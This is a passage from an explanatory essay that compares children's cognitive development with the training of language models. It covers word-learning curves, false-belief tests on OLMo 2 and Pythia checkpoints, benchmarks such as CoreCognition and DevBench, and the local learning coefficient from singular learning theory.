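The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. The pure accumulator fitted badly. It could match the checklists only if the ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 21 years. Frank also predicted the next checklist from five earlier ones for 371 Norwegian children who had at least six. Allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children. However, the data were too sparse to estimate each child's exponent reliably.

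For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversations with children, roughly what a child has heard by the age of three. The steepness of each word's surprisal curve gives an exponent:

κ = 0.434 / scale

These exponents clustered around 1 across the checkpoints of a training run. But such a run repeats the same text, so more training doesn't mean new experience. Frank therefore also trained separate models on 0.5 million to 24 million words of text, and again found no acceleration. This second comparison is cross-sectional because each amount of text has its own model, but all the models have the same design and the larger sets of text contain the smaller ones.

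### Are the two exponents comparable?

The child exponent describes how a child's ability grows across words, while the network exponent comes from a separate curve for each word. To check whether this explained the difference between the exponents, Frank fitted the networks' S-shaped curve to the children's data, replacing surprisal with the share of children who did not yet say each word.

| Data | Children | Main model | Same curve as the networks | Same curve, corrected |
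|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 | n/a | n/a | 1.2 | n/a |

The uncorrected figures are lower because they combine many children. If one child suddenly starts saying "spoon" at 18 months and another at 24 months, their average rises gradually even though each child learned the word suddenly. Frank estimated the size of this effect from data simulated with the accelerating model, so the correction depends on that model being right. Even without the correction, the children's curves are five to nine times as steep as the networks', so the choice of curve doesn't explain the gap.

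But the check doesn't make the two measurements equivalent, and a steep curve can arise without acceleration. Suppose a child says a word once she has heard it 36 times, and she hears it at random moments but a steady average rate. If she hears it an average of 30 times by 18 months, the average by 24 months is 40. Her chance of having heard it at least 36 times rises from about 16% to about 76%, so the odds rise about 17-fold. That corresponds to an exponent of nearly 10, even though every exposure counted equally.

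Frank's pure accumulator rules out this kind of learner because it assumes that the odds rise only in proportion to experience. Its poor fit is therefore weaker evidence for acceleration than it looks. The networks' average surprisal has no such threshold, but adding one could turn their gradual change into an abrupt one, as with the balance scale. Frank also warns that exponents aren't directly comparable between statistical models that make different assumptions about the words. When the model let some words separate children more sharply than others, the estimates rose to between 11.6 and 15.3.

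Frank compares "proportional returns", the share of the remaining error that extra experience removes. For GPT-2 this share stays constant, and each doubling of the training text removes about 20% of the remaining error. For children it rises with age. This comparison has a related weakness: the children's share depends on the same exponent, because Frank calculates it from the fitted model.

A better argument for acceleration comes from how often children hear a word before they say it. Frank estimated this by multiplying the word's frequency in speech to children by the amount of speech they have heard by the age when half of them say it. Children had heard later-learned nouns far fewer times than early ones, which a fixed requirement of 36 exposures for every word can't explain. But the trend was much weaker for verbs and adjectives, and the later nouns might be easier to learn from a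 few examples.

Parents' reports are also complicated by toddlers getting better at speaking. A child may understand "spoon" for months before she can say it, so an improvement in her speech would make her seem to learn many words faster. Frank acknowledges this, but also suggests reasons why learning might really accelerate, such as better memory, faster recognition of words and using known words to work out new ones. More speech from parents is an unlikely cause, since the amount of speech children heard per hour barely changed with age in four sets of recordings.

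There is good evidence that children's word-learning curves are much steeper than those of small GPT-2 models, but weaker evidence that children learn more from each new exposure. The result also doesn't extend to today's large models, which can often use a new word after seeing it once in a prompt. Frank notes that this ability usually emerges only after training on far more words than a child ever hears.

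### The order of grammatical learning

Researchers can use checkpoints to track abilities that go beyond individual words, from grammar to false-belief tasks. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues tested 48 GPT-2 models on grammar and meaning throughout training and compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to 6 years. The models learned the skills in a consistent order, which partly matched the children's. Even the skills they mastered last had been improving since the first steps of training, so the models were learning the skills in parallel.

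Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, made a similar comparison in Italian. They wrote 8,900 sentences of 17 types and used two theories of how children's grammar develops. The Growing Trees theory puts simple sentences and commands in stage 1, most questions in stage 2, and relative clauses and "why" questions in stage 3. The Neo-Emergentist theory groups nearly all of these sentences into two stages.

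Researchers measured how unpredictable each sentence was to four models, adjusting for sentence length. Dividing the sentences into the three Growing Trees stages helped explain the scores of all four models, while the two-stage division didn't. But only the model trained on child-directed speech clearly separated all three stages. "Why" questions, which Italian children produce late, were easy for every model, and simple sentences with an object, which children produce early, were unexpectedly hard.

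Those four models had finished training, so the scores show which sentences they found hard, not when they learned them. Rossi and colleagues could follow only the child-directed model over time, through ten epochs on 3 million tokens. A higher score means that the sentences were less predictable:

| | Stage 1 sentences | Stage 2 sentences | Stage 3 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
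| After epoch 10 | 40.7 | 61.1 | 62.3 |

The order was already there after the first epoch, and all three scores then fell together. The Growing Trees theory instead predicts that children gain access to a whole group of structures at one time and to the next group later. These averages also don't adjust for length, and stage 1 includes one-word commands such as "Corri!" ("Run!"). The order of difficulty therefore matches that of children, but there is little sign that the model learned the sentences in stages. Checkpoints within the first epoch might show more.

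Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, compared how well GPT-2 learned verb meaning and grammar during the first epoch of training. Their verb test checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence like "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" than to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". Their grammar test made the same comparison between sentences like "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" and "The painters in front of the waiter enjoys". After one epoch of child-directed speech, the models scored almost 80% on verb meaning and less than 60% on grammar, where guessing would give 50%.

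Verb meaning also came first in models trained on adult conversation, books and news, or Wikipedia, although grammar caught up sooner with written text. However, the order depends on how hard the two tests are. The grammar test requires the model to ignore a distracting noun, whereas the verb-meaning test uses words that often occur together, such as "sit" and "stool". When Padovani and colleagues shuffled the words within each training sentence, models trained on child-directed speech still scored about 80% on verb meaning, so much of what that test measures doesn't require grammar. The study also has no data from children, so it can't show that they learn in the same order.

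Small models never learn some grammatical structures well enough for researchers to compare the order in which models and children learn them. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites estimates that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words score barely above chance on tests of how to form questions, regardless of which text they are trained on.

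## Children's milestone tests given to AI models

A child's result on a milestone test is informative mainly because we know the child's age. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave children the false-belief task. They told them about a boy called Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is out, and asked where Maxi would look for it. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of 6- to 9-year-olds. Children who pass can apparently keep track of a belief that they know to be wrong.

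Researchers often use human ages to describe how well trained AI models perform on tests. *CogLM* (2024), a set of 1,220 questions based on Piaget's theory, likened GPT-4 to a 20-year-old. *KidVis* (2026) compares models with 6- and 7-year-olds on visual tests, and *BabyVision* (2026) compares them with children at several stages of development. Matching a model to an age means only that its score on one test is similar to that of people that age. The model may have reached its score in a different way, and it may fail other tests that a person of that age would find easy.

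### Why a model's size is not its age

Most studies that claim to show how an ability develops in AI models are cross-sectional. They compare finished models of different sizes, but a large model does not start out as a small one. The small models may also have had nearly as much training as the large ones. In OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, the 1-billion-weight model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the 13-billion-weight model on about 5 trillion, so they are nearly the same age if age is measured by training. Models from different companies also differ in their training data and post-training, so a difference between a small and a large one may have little to do with size.

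Testing one model's checkpoints avoids these problems, but few developers release them. The largest Piagetian study therefore had to use finished models.

### CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions about images and videos. It covers 12 abilities, which the paper assigns to Piaget's stages. Five, including object permanence, belong to infancy. Four belong to the concrete operational stage (about ages 7 to 11), including conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. The other three belong to the formal operational stage, which begins at about age 12.

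They tested 230 models and found that the models generally did worse on the abilities that children acquire earlier. These are some of the scores for people and two OpenAI models, in percent:

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Infancy | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Object permanence | Infancy | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Taking another's visual perspective | Concrete operational | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
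| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Tool use | Formal operational | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

The human scores in the table come from adults, so the labels "early" and "late" are based on Piaget's theory and not on how children did on these questions. Some of the labels are doubtful. The benchmark lists understanding intentions as one of the last abilities to develop, yet 11-month-olds in the Baby Intuitions study expected shapes to pursue goals. Labeling that ability "early" would weaken the pattern.

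Task demands may also explain some of the failures. In one object-permanence task, the model has to follow a ball hidden under one of several shuffled cups, which requires memory as well as a belief that the ball still exists. When Li and colleagues added a short description of the concept to the prompt, accuracy rose by more than six percentage points.

As models got larger, they improved less on seven of the nine earlier abilities than on the formal operational ones, and they got worse at perspective-taking. Several infant abilities also correlated only weakly with later ones. Li and colleagues infer that the models lack the early foundations that children build on. But the evidence is cross-sectional, and Demetriou and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable in children.

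Their control for shortcuts is more persuasive. They altered the images or videos in 45 questions to reverse the correct answers. For example, a bridge in a photograph looks narrower in the distance although its width is constant, and an altered version could show a bridge that really does narrow. A model that understands the concept should get both versions right, while one that relies on familiar patterns should get only the original right. Almost no model did equally well on both versions, and some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered ones. With 45 pairs, though, each model's score has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

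*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) tests 112 models on conservation. It pairs each conservation question with one in which the quantity does change, and gives credit only if a model gets both right. A model that always answered "the same amount" would average 50% on the individual questions but get no pairs right. The paper concludes that the models cannot reason about physical transformation. Seven people averaged 98% on a sample of the questions.

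On CoreCognition, the overall gap between models and people has nearly closed. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0. GPT-5 scored 78.5 and people scored 79.1. By the same conversion, o1, the best of the original models in the published table, would have scored about 60. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models may well do better, but CoreCognition scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find. We can't tell from the average whether the early abilities have caught up, or whether GPT-5 would pass the altered questions. Across the eight benchmarks that Cai and colleagues used, GPT-5 was still well behind people at perspective-taking.

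### Comparing checkpoints with children

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DevBench*, used data from children as well as adults, and asked whether models make the same mistakes as people. Their benchmark has seven language tasks for models that match pictures with text. In the vocabulary task, 3- to 12-year-olds and adults heard a word such as "typewriter" and chose among four pictures, in this case a typewriter, a printer, sunglasses and a drumstick. The score measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's choices:

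divergence = the sum, over all pictures, of people's share × ln(people's share / model's probability)

Suppose 70% of young children choose the typewriter, 20% the printer and 5% each of the others. A model with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. A model that gives the typewriter 70%, the drumstick 20% and the others 5% each has a divergence of about 0.21. The two models are equally accurate, but only the first makes children's mistakes. (The real score first adjusts each model's overall confidence to fit people's choices as well as possible.)

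On vocabulary, less accurate fully trained models answered more like younger children, and more accurate ones answered more like older children and adults. Tan and colleagues found the same trend over training when they tested 32 checkpoints of one model, OpenCLIP. However, similarity to people rose with accuracy, so an early checkpoint may resemble a young child partly because both get many words wrong.

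The trend did not extend to the tasks about meaning. With training, the similarity between the model's word associations and people's hardly changed, and the model's judgements of which objects are alike became less like adults'. On a task based on the looking behaviour of 73 infants, an untrained network matched the infants better than any trained model did. It scored 0.246, almost as high as the 0.251 found when half the infants were compared with the other half. Since an untrained network did best, the task can't be measuring something that models learn in training.

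*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) built on the benchmark by introducing Machine-DevBench, and reports that scores on the new benchmark closely tracked those on the original across 16 models.

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, covered a wider range of abilities. They tested 1,232 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of language models in eight sizes that all read the same text in the same order. The tests covered four areas:

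- **Number:** people take longer to compare close numbers, such as 8 and 9, than distant ones. The linking hypothesis was that more similar internal representations correspond to slower comparisons.
- **Language:** the model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.
- **Concepts:** people consider a pigeon a more typical bird than an ostrich, and the model's probabilities should reflect this.
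- **Reasoning:** the model completes abstract patterns from a visual intelligence test, rewritten as numbers.

Most of the improvement came between 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training. Language improved mainly between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and reasoning between 1 billion and 20 billion. Shah and colleagues describe this order as only weakly consistent with child development, in which language also comes first. The match is not much evidence, because two abilities can come in only two orders and these periods overlap. The eight model sizes are also not independent repetitions, because a quirk in the order of the training text would affect them all. The models did not master every test, and their typicality scores still had a correlation of less than 0.3 with people's by the end of training.

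In a later post, *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up*, Shah reports that the typicality and number effects appear in mid-sized models when the prompts match the human tasks, so the timing of a milestone can depend on how the test is worded. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) has since used tests of number, concepts and reasoning to evaluate a new training method.

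### False beliefs over the course of training

The most detailed checkpoint studies of a single milestone use 192 short passages that Sean Trott and colleagues published in 2023. The passages come from 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. In half the versions, David is away when Marta moves the wine, so he has a false belief about where it is. In the other half, he watches her, so his belief is true. The last sentence either mentions his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only implies it ("David goes to get the wine from the"). The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't succeed by always picking the one mentioned last.

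In June 2026, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave these passages to checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia. They compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

log-odds = log₂(probability of the original place / probability of the new place)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the base-2 log-odds of "garage" over "fridge" are 2. A positive value means the model favors "garage", which is correct when David's belief is false and wrong when it is true. The test needs both false-belief and true-belief passages because a model that always chose the original place would get every false-belief passage right.

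The Pythia models stayed near chance at every size, including 12 billion weights. The smallest OLMo 2 model did too, although it had trained on more than ten times as much text as any Pythia model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, late in the main phase of pretraining. Neither size nor the amount of training was enough on its own. The two families also trained on different text, which may account for some of the difference between them.

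Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran a parallel study with the same passages. They tested 17 models and followed OLMo 2 through pretraining. The table shows how often each model chose the original place, calculated from their accuracy scores at the end of pretraining. A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when David's belief is false and 0% when it is true.

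| OLMo 2 model | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

The 13-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to what David knew with "goes to get" than with "thinks", even though its false-belief score with "goes to get" was close to guessing. With "thinks", it scored very well on false-belief passages, but it chose the original place nearly as often when David had watched the move. The gap between the two conditions was 13 percentage points with "thinks" and 44 with "goes to get".

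The verb "thinks" seems to make the models more likely to answer with the object's original place. People tend to say "David thinks" when David may be wrong and "David knows" when he is right, so a model could learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs. Human readers show a similar but smaller effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating the average difference in a 7-billion-parameter model's internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" wordings. Adding this difference to the activity for "goes to get" passages improved the false-belief answers and made the true-belief answers worse, as the explanation predicts.

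Accuracy on false-belief passages with "goes to get" was well below chance for most of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 30% across its checkpoints and was only slightly above chance at the end. The late rise coincided with a sudden fall in accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks". A growing preference for the original place would produce both changes, so the rise can't all be attributed to better reasoning about beliefs. But this preference can't explain the whole rise, because on its own it would leave the average over all four conditions at 50%, and that average reached 64% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 73% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

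Post-training helped the 13-billion-parameter model most on false beliefs implied by "goes to get", a wording that gives no hint, but the effect of "thinks" remained. The gains came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, across their 17 models, instruction tuning reduced the difficulty with implied false beliefs, while additional training for reasoning increased it.

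### Does a sensible order of emergence indicate real competence?

To work out where David will look, a reader needs to know where the wine was and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues therefore tested whether OLMo 2 learned to answer questions about these facts before it learned to predict where he would look. They added four new endings to each passage to test the model on where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its first location and who moved it to the second.

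The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to report the object's location before it improved on false beliefs, and it reported location more accurately. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a wider gap between grammar and beliefs. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its pretraining data, but needed 12.5% to beat chance on false beliefs. They describe this as about 25 times longer, but the percentages give a factor of 250. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, 12.5% is about 500 to 600 billion tokens. Pythia was trained on only 300 billion, so its training may have been too short.

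The argument for competence is that nothing would lead a model relying on unrelated tricks to learn these abilities in a sensible order. This order is weak support, though Rivière and colleagues call it encouraging. The story states the wine's location outright, while David's belief has to be inferred, so almost any learner would find the location easier. Order is more useful as evidence against competence, because a model that passes a test before it has an ability the test requires must be passing in some other way.

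The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model couldn't reliably say who had put the object in its original place, and tended to name the character who moved it later. Rewording the questions didn't help. The model also made mistakes about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knew where it was. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the original place, especially if David had a false belief about the wine's location. It seems to have learned to respond to several features of the story without combining them into a consistent account of who knows what.

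This fits earlier findings by Tomer Ullman in 2023, and by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in 2024, that small changes to a false-belief story made models fail questions they had previously answered correctly. Newer, larger commercial models have matched adults on similar tests, but their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included the test questions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and confirmed that it didn't contain the 192 passages. But stories with the same plot are common in psychology texts, and the researchers suspect that the 32-billion-parameter model had learned the general pattern.

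Psychologists also disagree about what the task measures in children. Paul Bloom and Tim German argued in 2000 that passing it requires more than an understanding of beliefs. Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon maintain that children under two can pass a version without complex language, while others accept only verbal tests as evidence. If Scott and Baillargeon are right, the usual passing age of four or five reflects the demands of the verbal task, and a language model that passes it hasn't reached a four-year-old's understanding of other people. The two checkpoint studies draw on conflicting evidence about the test's value. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite findings that children's scores are stable on retesting and related to everyday social skills. Rivière and colleagues cite work in which the scores had little relation to other measures of the same ability, and therefore treat the task as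 a measure of sensitivity to mental states, leaving open whether it captures a broader ability to understand other minds.

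## Finding stages inside a training run

When researchers test checkpoints on children's milestones, the results depend on which tests they choose. Other researchers look for stages without these tests, by studying a network's weights and how its loss responds when the weights change. In the simplest case, one formula describes the network's entire course of learning.

### Why a simple network learns in steps

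Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed that a very simple network does the same. Given an item, such as a canary, the network learns to predict properties such as "can move" and "can fly". It has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning that each unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

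A hidden layer changes how a linear network learns, although it adds nothing to what the network can compute. The output depends on the product of the two layers' weights. While both sets of weights are close to zero, adjusting either one has little effect, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up.

The training data contain several distinctions, each linking a group of items to a group of properties. A distinction's strength, s, is larger if it accounts for more of the data, so "animal or plant" is stronger than "bird or fish". The network's grasp of a distinction, a, grows from a small starting value, a₀, towards s:

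a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is time in epochs, and τ is a constant that gets smaller as the learning rate rises. Setting a to s/2 gives the half-way time:

half-way time = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Suppose a₀ is 0.001. A distinction of strength 4 is half learned at (τ/8) × ln(3,999), or about 1.04τ, and a distinction of strength 1 at (τ/2) × ln(999), or about 3.45τ. When the stronger distinction is 90% learned, at about 1.3τ, the weaker one is just over 1% learned. Without a hidden layer, every distinction would be half learned at about 0.69τ, whatever its strength, and there would be no sequence of steps.

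The theory also explains some temporary errors. The network first predicts, correctly, that salmon don't fly. As it learns that animals differ from plants, it treats salmon more like canaries and predicts more strongly that salmon can fly. This error shrinks once the network learns to separate birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. Unlike the 1986 past-tense network, this one makes its errors without any change in the training data.

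The formula assumes small starting weights, gradual learning and largely uncorrelated inputs, and the match with children is qualitative. Still, it shows that step-like learning needs neither explicit rules nor a change in what the learner experiences. (Deep linear networks can also have critical periods.)

### The local learning coefficient

Nobody can list in advance the distinctions a language model will learn. Researchers in singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, instead study the loss around a network's current weights. Their main measure, the local learning coefficient, is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss.

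Take a single weight, and let w be its distance from its trained value. If the loss rises by w², it stays within a tolerance ε as long as w is no larger than √ε. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter therefore makes the permitted range 10 times smaller. If the loss rises by w⁴, the range shrinks less. The coefficient, λ, is the exponent in this relationship (which leaves out a logarithmic factor):

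volume of low-loss weights ∝ ε^λ

| How the loss depends on the weight | Permitted range when ε is 100 times smaller | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 10 times smaller | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | About 3.2 times smaller | 1/4 |
| Not at all | Unchanged | 0 |

The contributions of independent weights add up. Steepness makes no difference, so 5w² contributes the same as w². If the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, as in (u + v)², the weights can offset each other, and together they contribute 1/2. The coefficient is therefore something like a count of the weights the network really uses, and researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

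They estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes many small steps, each of which combines a gradient step, some random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. It then compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

estimated λ = scaling constant × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Suppose the scaling constant is 20, the checkpoint's loss is 3.0 and the average loss at nearby weights is 4.5. The estimate is then 20 × (4.5 − 3.0) = 30. If many nearby weights were almost as good as the checkpoint's, the average loss would be only slightly above 3.0 and the estimate would be lower.

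The reason to expect stages comes from Watanabe's analysis of an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs up all possible weights in the light of the data. After n examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × ln(n)

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.3 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.2 and a coefficient of 40:

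| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 + 69 = 369 | 200 + 276 = 476 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 + 92 = 3,092 | 2,000 + 368 = 2,368 |

The learner favours the simple solution until about 2,300 examples, then switches to the complex one. But networks learn by gradient steps, and nobody has shown in general that gradient training makes the same switches.

### Five stages in a small language model

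In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the coefficient to divide a training run into stages. Their language model had about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. They estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope was close to zero. They treated each plateau as a boundary between stages, on the theory that the network stayed near one kind of solution there before moving to another.

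The stages here are periods of change and the boundaries between them are pauses, which reverses Piaget's picture. The model's behaviour therefore isn't necessarily stable during a stage.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word order |
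| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. For example, if a rare surname has already appeared in a text, the model can complete it after its first few letters. Induction heads rely on the previous-token heads from stage 3, and the heads involved were already starting to work together in stage 2, before the model's output measurably changed.

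Catherine Olsson and colleagues had described the formation of induction heads in 2022. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that they studied 34 models, and that every model with more than one layer changed abruptly at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The coefficient also picked up this change, which is reassuring because researchers had already found it in another way.

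Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, which varied the starting weights and the order of the data. Stages 1 to 4 appeared in every run, but Stage 5 split into two or more stages in three of the five. The estimates are also noisy late in training. Stage 5 takes up two-thirds of the run, so the method leaves most of the training unexplained.

They also trained a network of about 50,000 weights to continue a series of examples from a simple equation. Training again had five stages, though they found no significant change in the last. Standard measures of the loss's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries between stages. The coefficient fell in two of the later stages, and the network got worse at handling unusually large inputs while it kept improving on typical ones. Neither the free-energy example nor the theory of deep linear networks explains a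 fall in the coefficient, because in both, learning makes the network more complex.

The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by pulling the sampler back toward the checkpoint strongly enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

### Following individual tokens and training examples

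A single coefficient for the whole network can't show which parts are changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) calculated the coefficient separately for individual components and used the results to follow how attention heads become more specialised.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how each of the 16 heads in the same small model affected the prediction of individual tokens. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, which they reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. Tokens of different types were mixed early in training and later separated. As induction heads formed, for instance, tokens that continued a repeated sequence moved away from the rest.

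The map also showed a new feature, a separate cluster of spaces that came after other spaces, which the researchers called a "spacing fin". The model seems to have developed a way of counting these spaces, but how it does this is still unknown. The maps looked similar across four seeds, but maps of this kind can distort distances, and the spacing fin is probably partly due to how the model's text was split into tokens. The four maps of training also came from checkpoints at the ends of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues had found, so they can't independently confirm the stage boundaries.

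In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another, and how this effect changed over training. In a deep linear network like the one Saxe and colleagues analysed, extra weight on "dog" at first lowered the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. It raised the loss later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. The effect peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction, and retraining the network without "dog" produced a similar pattern.

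The same measure gave a less precise result on Pythia. The influence of repeated sequences on one another began to grow after about 128 steps and peaked at around step 30,000. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, so the peak came at about 63 billion tokens, long after the abrupt change that Olsson's team reported. The theory predicts peaks at transitions, so either this transition is very long or the influence also reflects how the model uses its induction heads after they form.

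### Why safety researchers are interested

This research belongs to developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms form during training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary testing is not enough for safety, and that researchers also need to know how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour. Most methods for making a model behave as intended change what it trains on, such as example answers or human ratings. But two networks can do equally well on the same training data while computing their answers differently, and they may then behave differently in new situations.

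Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have a more specific worry, based on free energy. Suppose the simple solution in the earlier example behaves in a way the developers don't want, and the complex one does what they intended. Training could favour the simple solution for a while even though the intended one has a lower loss. This assumes that gradient training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which remains a hypothesis. The researchers also discuss the objections that this kind of understanding may be unnecessary for safety or too hard to achieve.

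Kendiukhov describes the more practical hope of watching for precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervening before it develops. Researchers would need to recognise a transition in time to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that they have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events after training finished, and that nobody has yet demonstrated predicting a transition before it happened.

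### Larger models

Ordinary language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the one with five stages. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) tested the geometric approach on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. The researchers examined whether the geometry around a component's weights changes when the component's role changes, as it should if geometry is a good guide to development. They did not look for stages.

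The task was to close nested brackets correctly. Ji and colleagues first identified the 26 components involved by altering parts of the model and observing how its answers changed. Then, at all 154 checkpoints, they measured how steeply the loss rose when each of the model's 144 components changed, and how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that component. Changes in the two measures had a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they paired a component's steepness with the typical effect of removal across the whole model, so most of the association reflects a trend that all the components share.

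The local learning coefficient is also closer to a count of the directions in which a component's weights are constrained than to a measure of steepness. That count had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of removal for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. A part of the network can apparently become much more important without becoming more complex in this sense, and the coefficient could miss that kind of development.

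Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, enough to change the model's predictions. Estimates made this way in large models may therefore be poor measures of the checkpoint itself. This is a serious problem for extending the method, although the finding comes from only one model and one artificial task.

Other measures divide large training runs into different phases. *Logic Before Language* (2026) cites an analysis of models' internal representations that found three phases, called warm-up, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each moment in a sequence to one of a few recurring states. Models went through the same phases however their training text was ordered, even when the order was based on the ages at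 which children learn words. The order affected only how long they spent in each phase. This consistency is good evidence that the phases are not an accident of one run, but a hidden Markov model will divide even a smooth trend into states.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free-energy theory to learning from rewards. It predicts that an agent will move in stages from simple strategies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well.

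### How scoring can create a jump

As with the cut-offs in the balance-scale network, a pass-or-fail score can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, equal gains per token produce very unequal gains in the score:

| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
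|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

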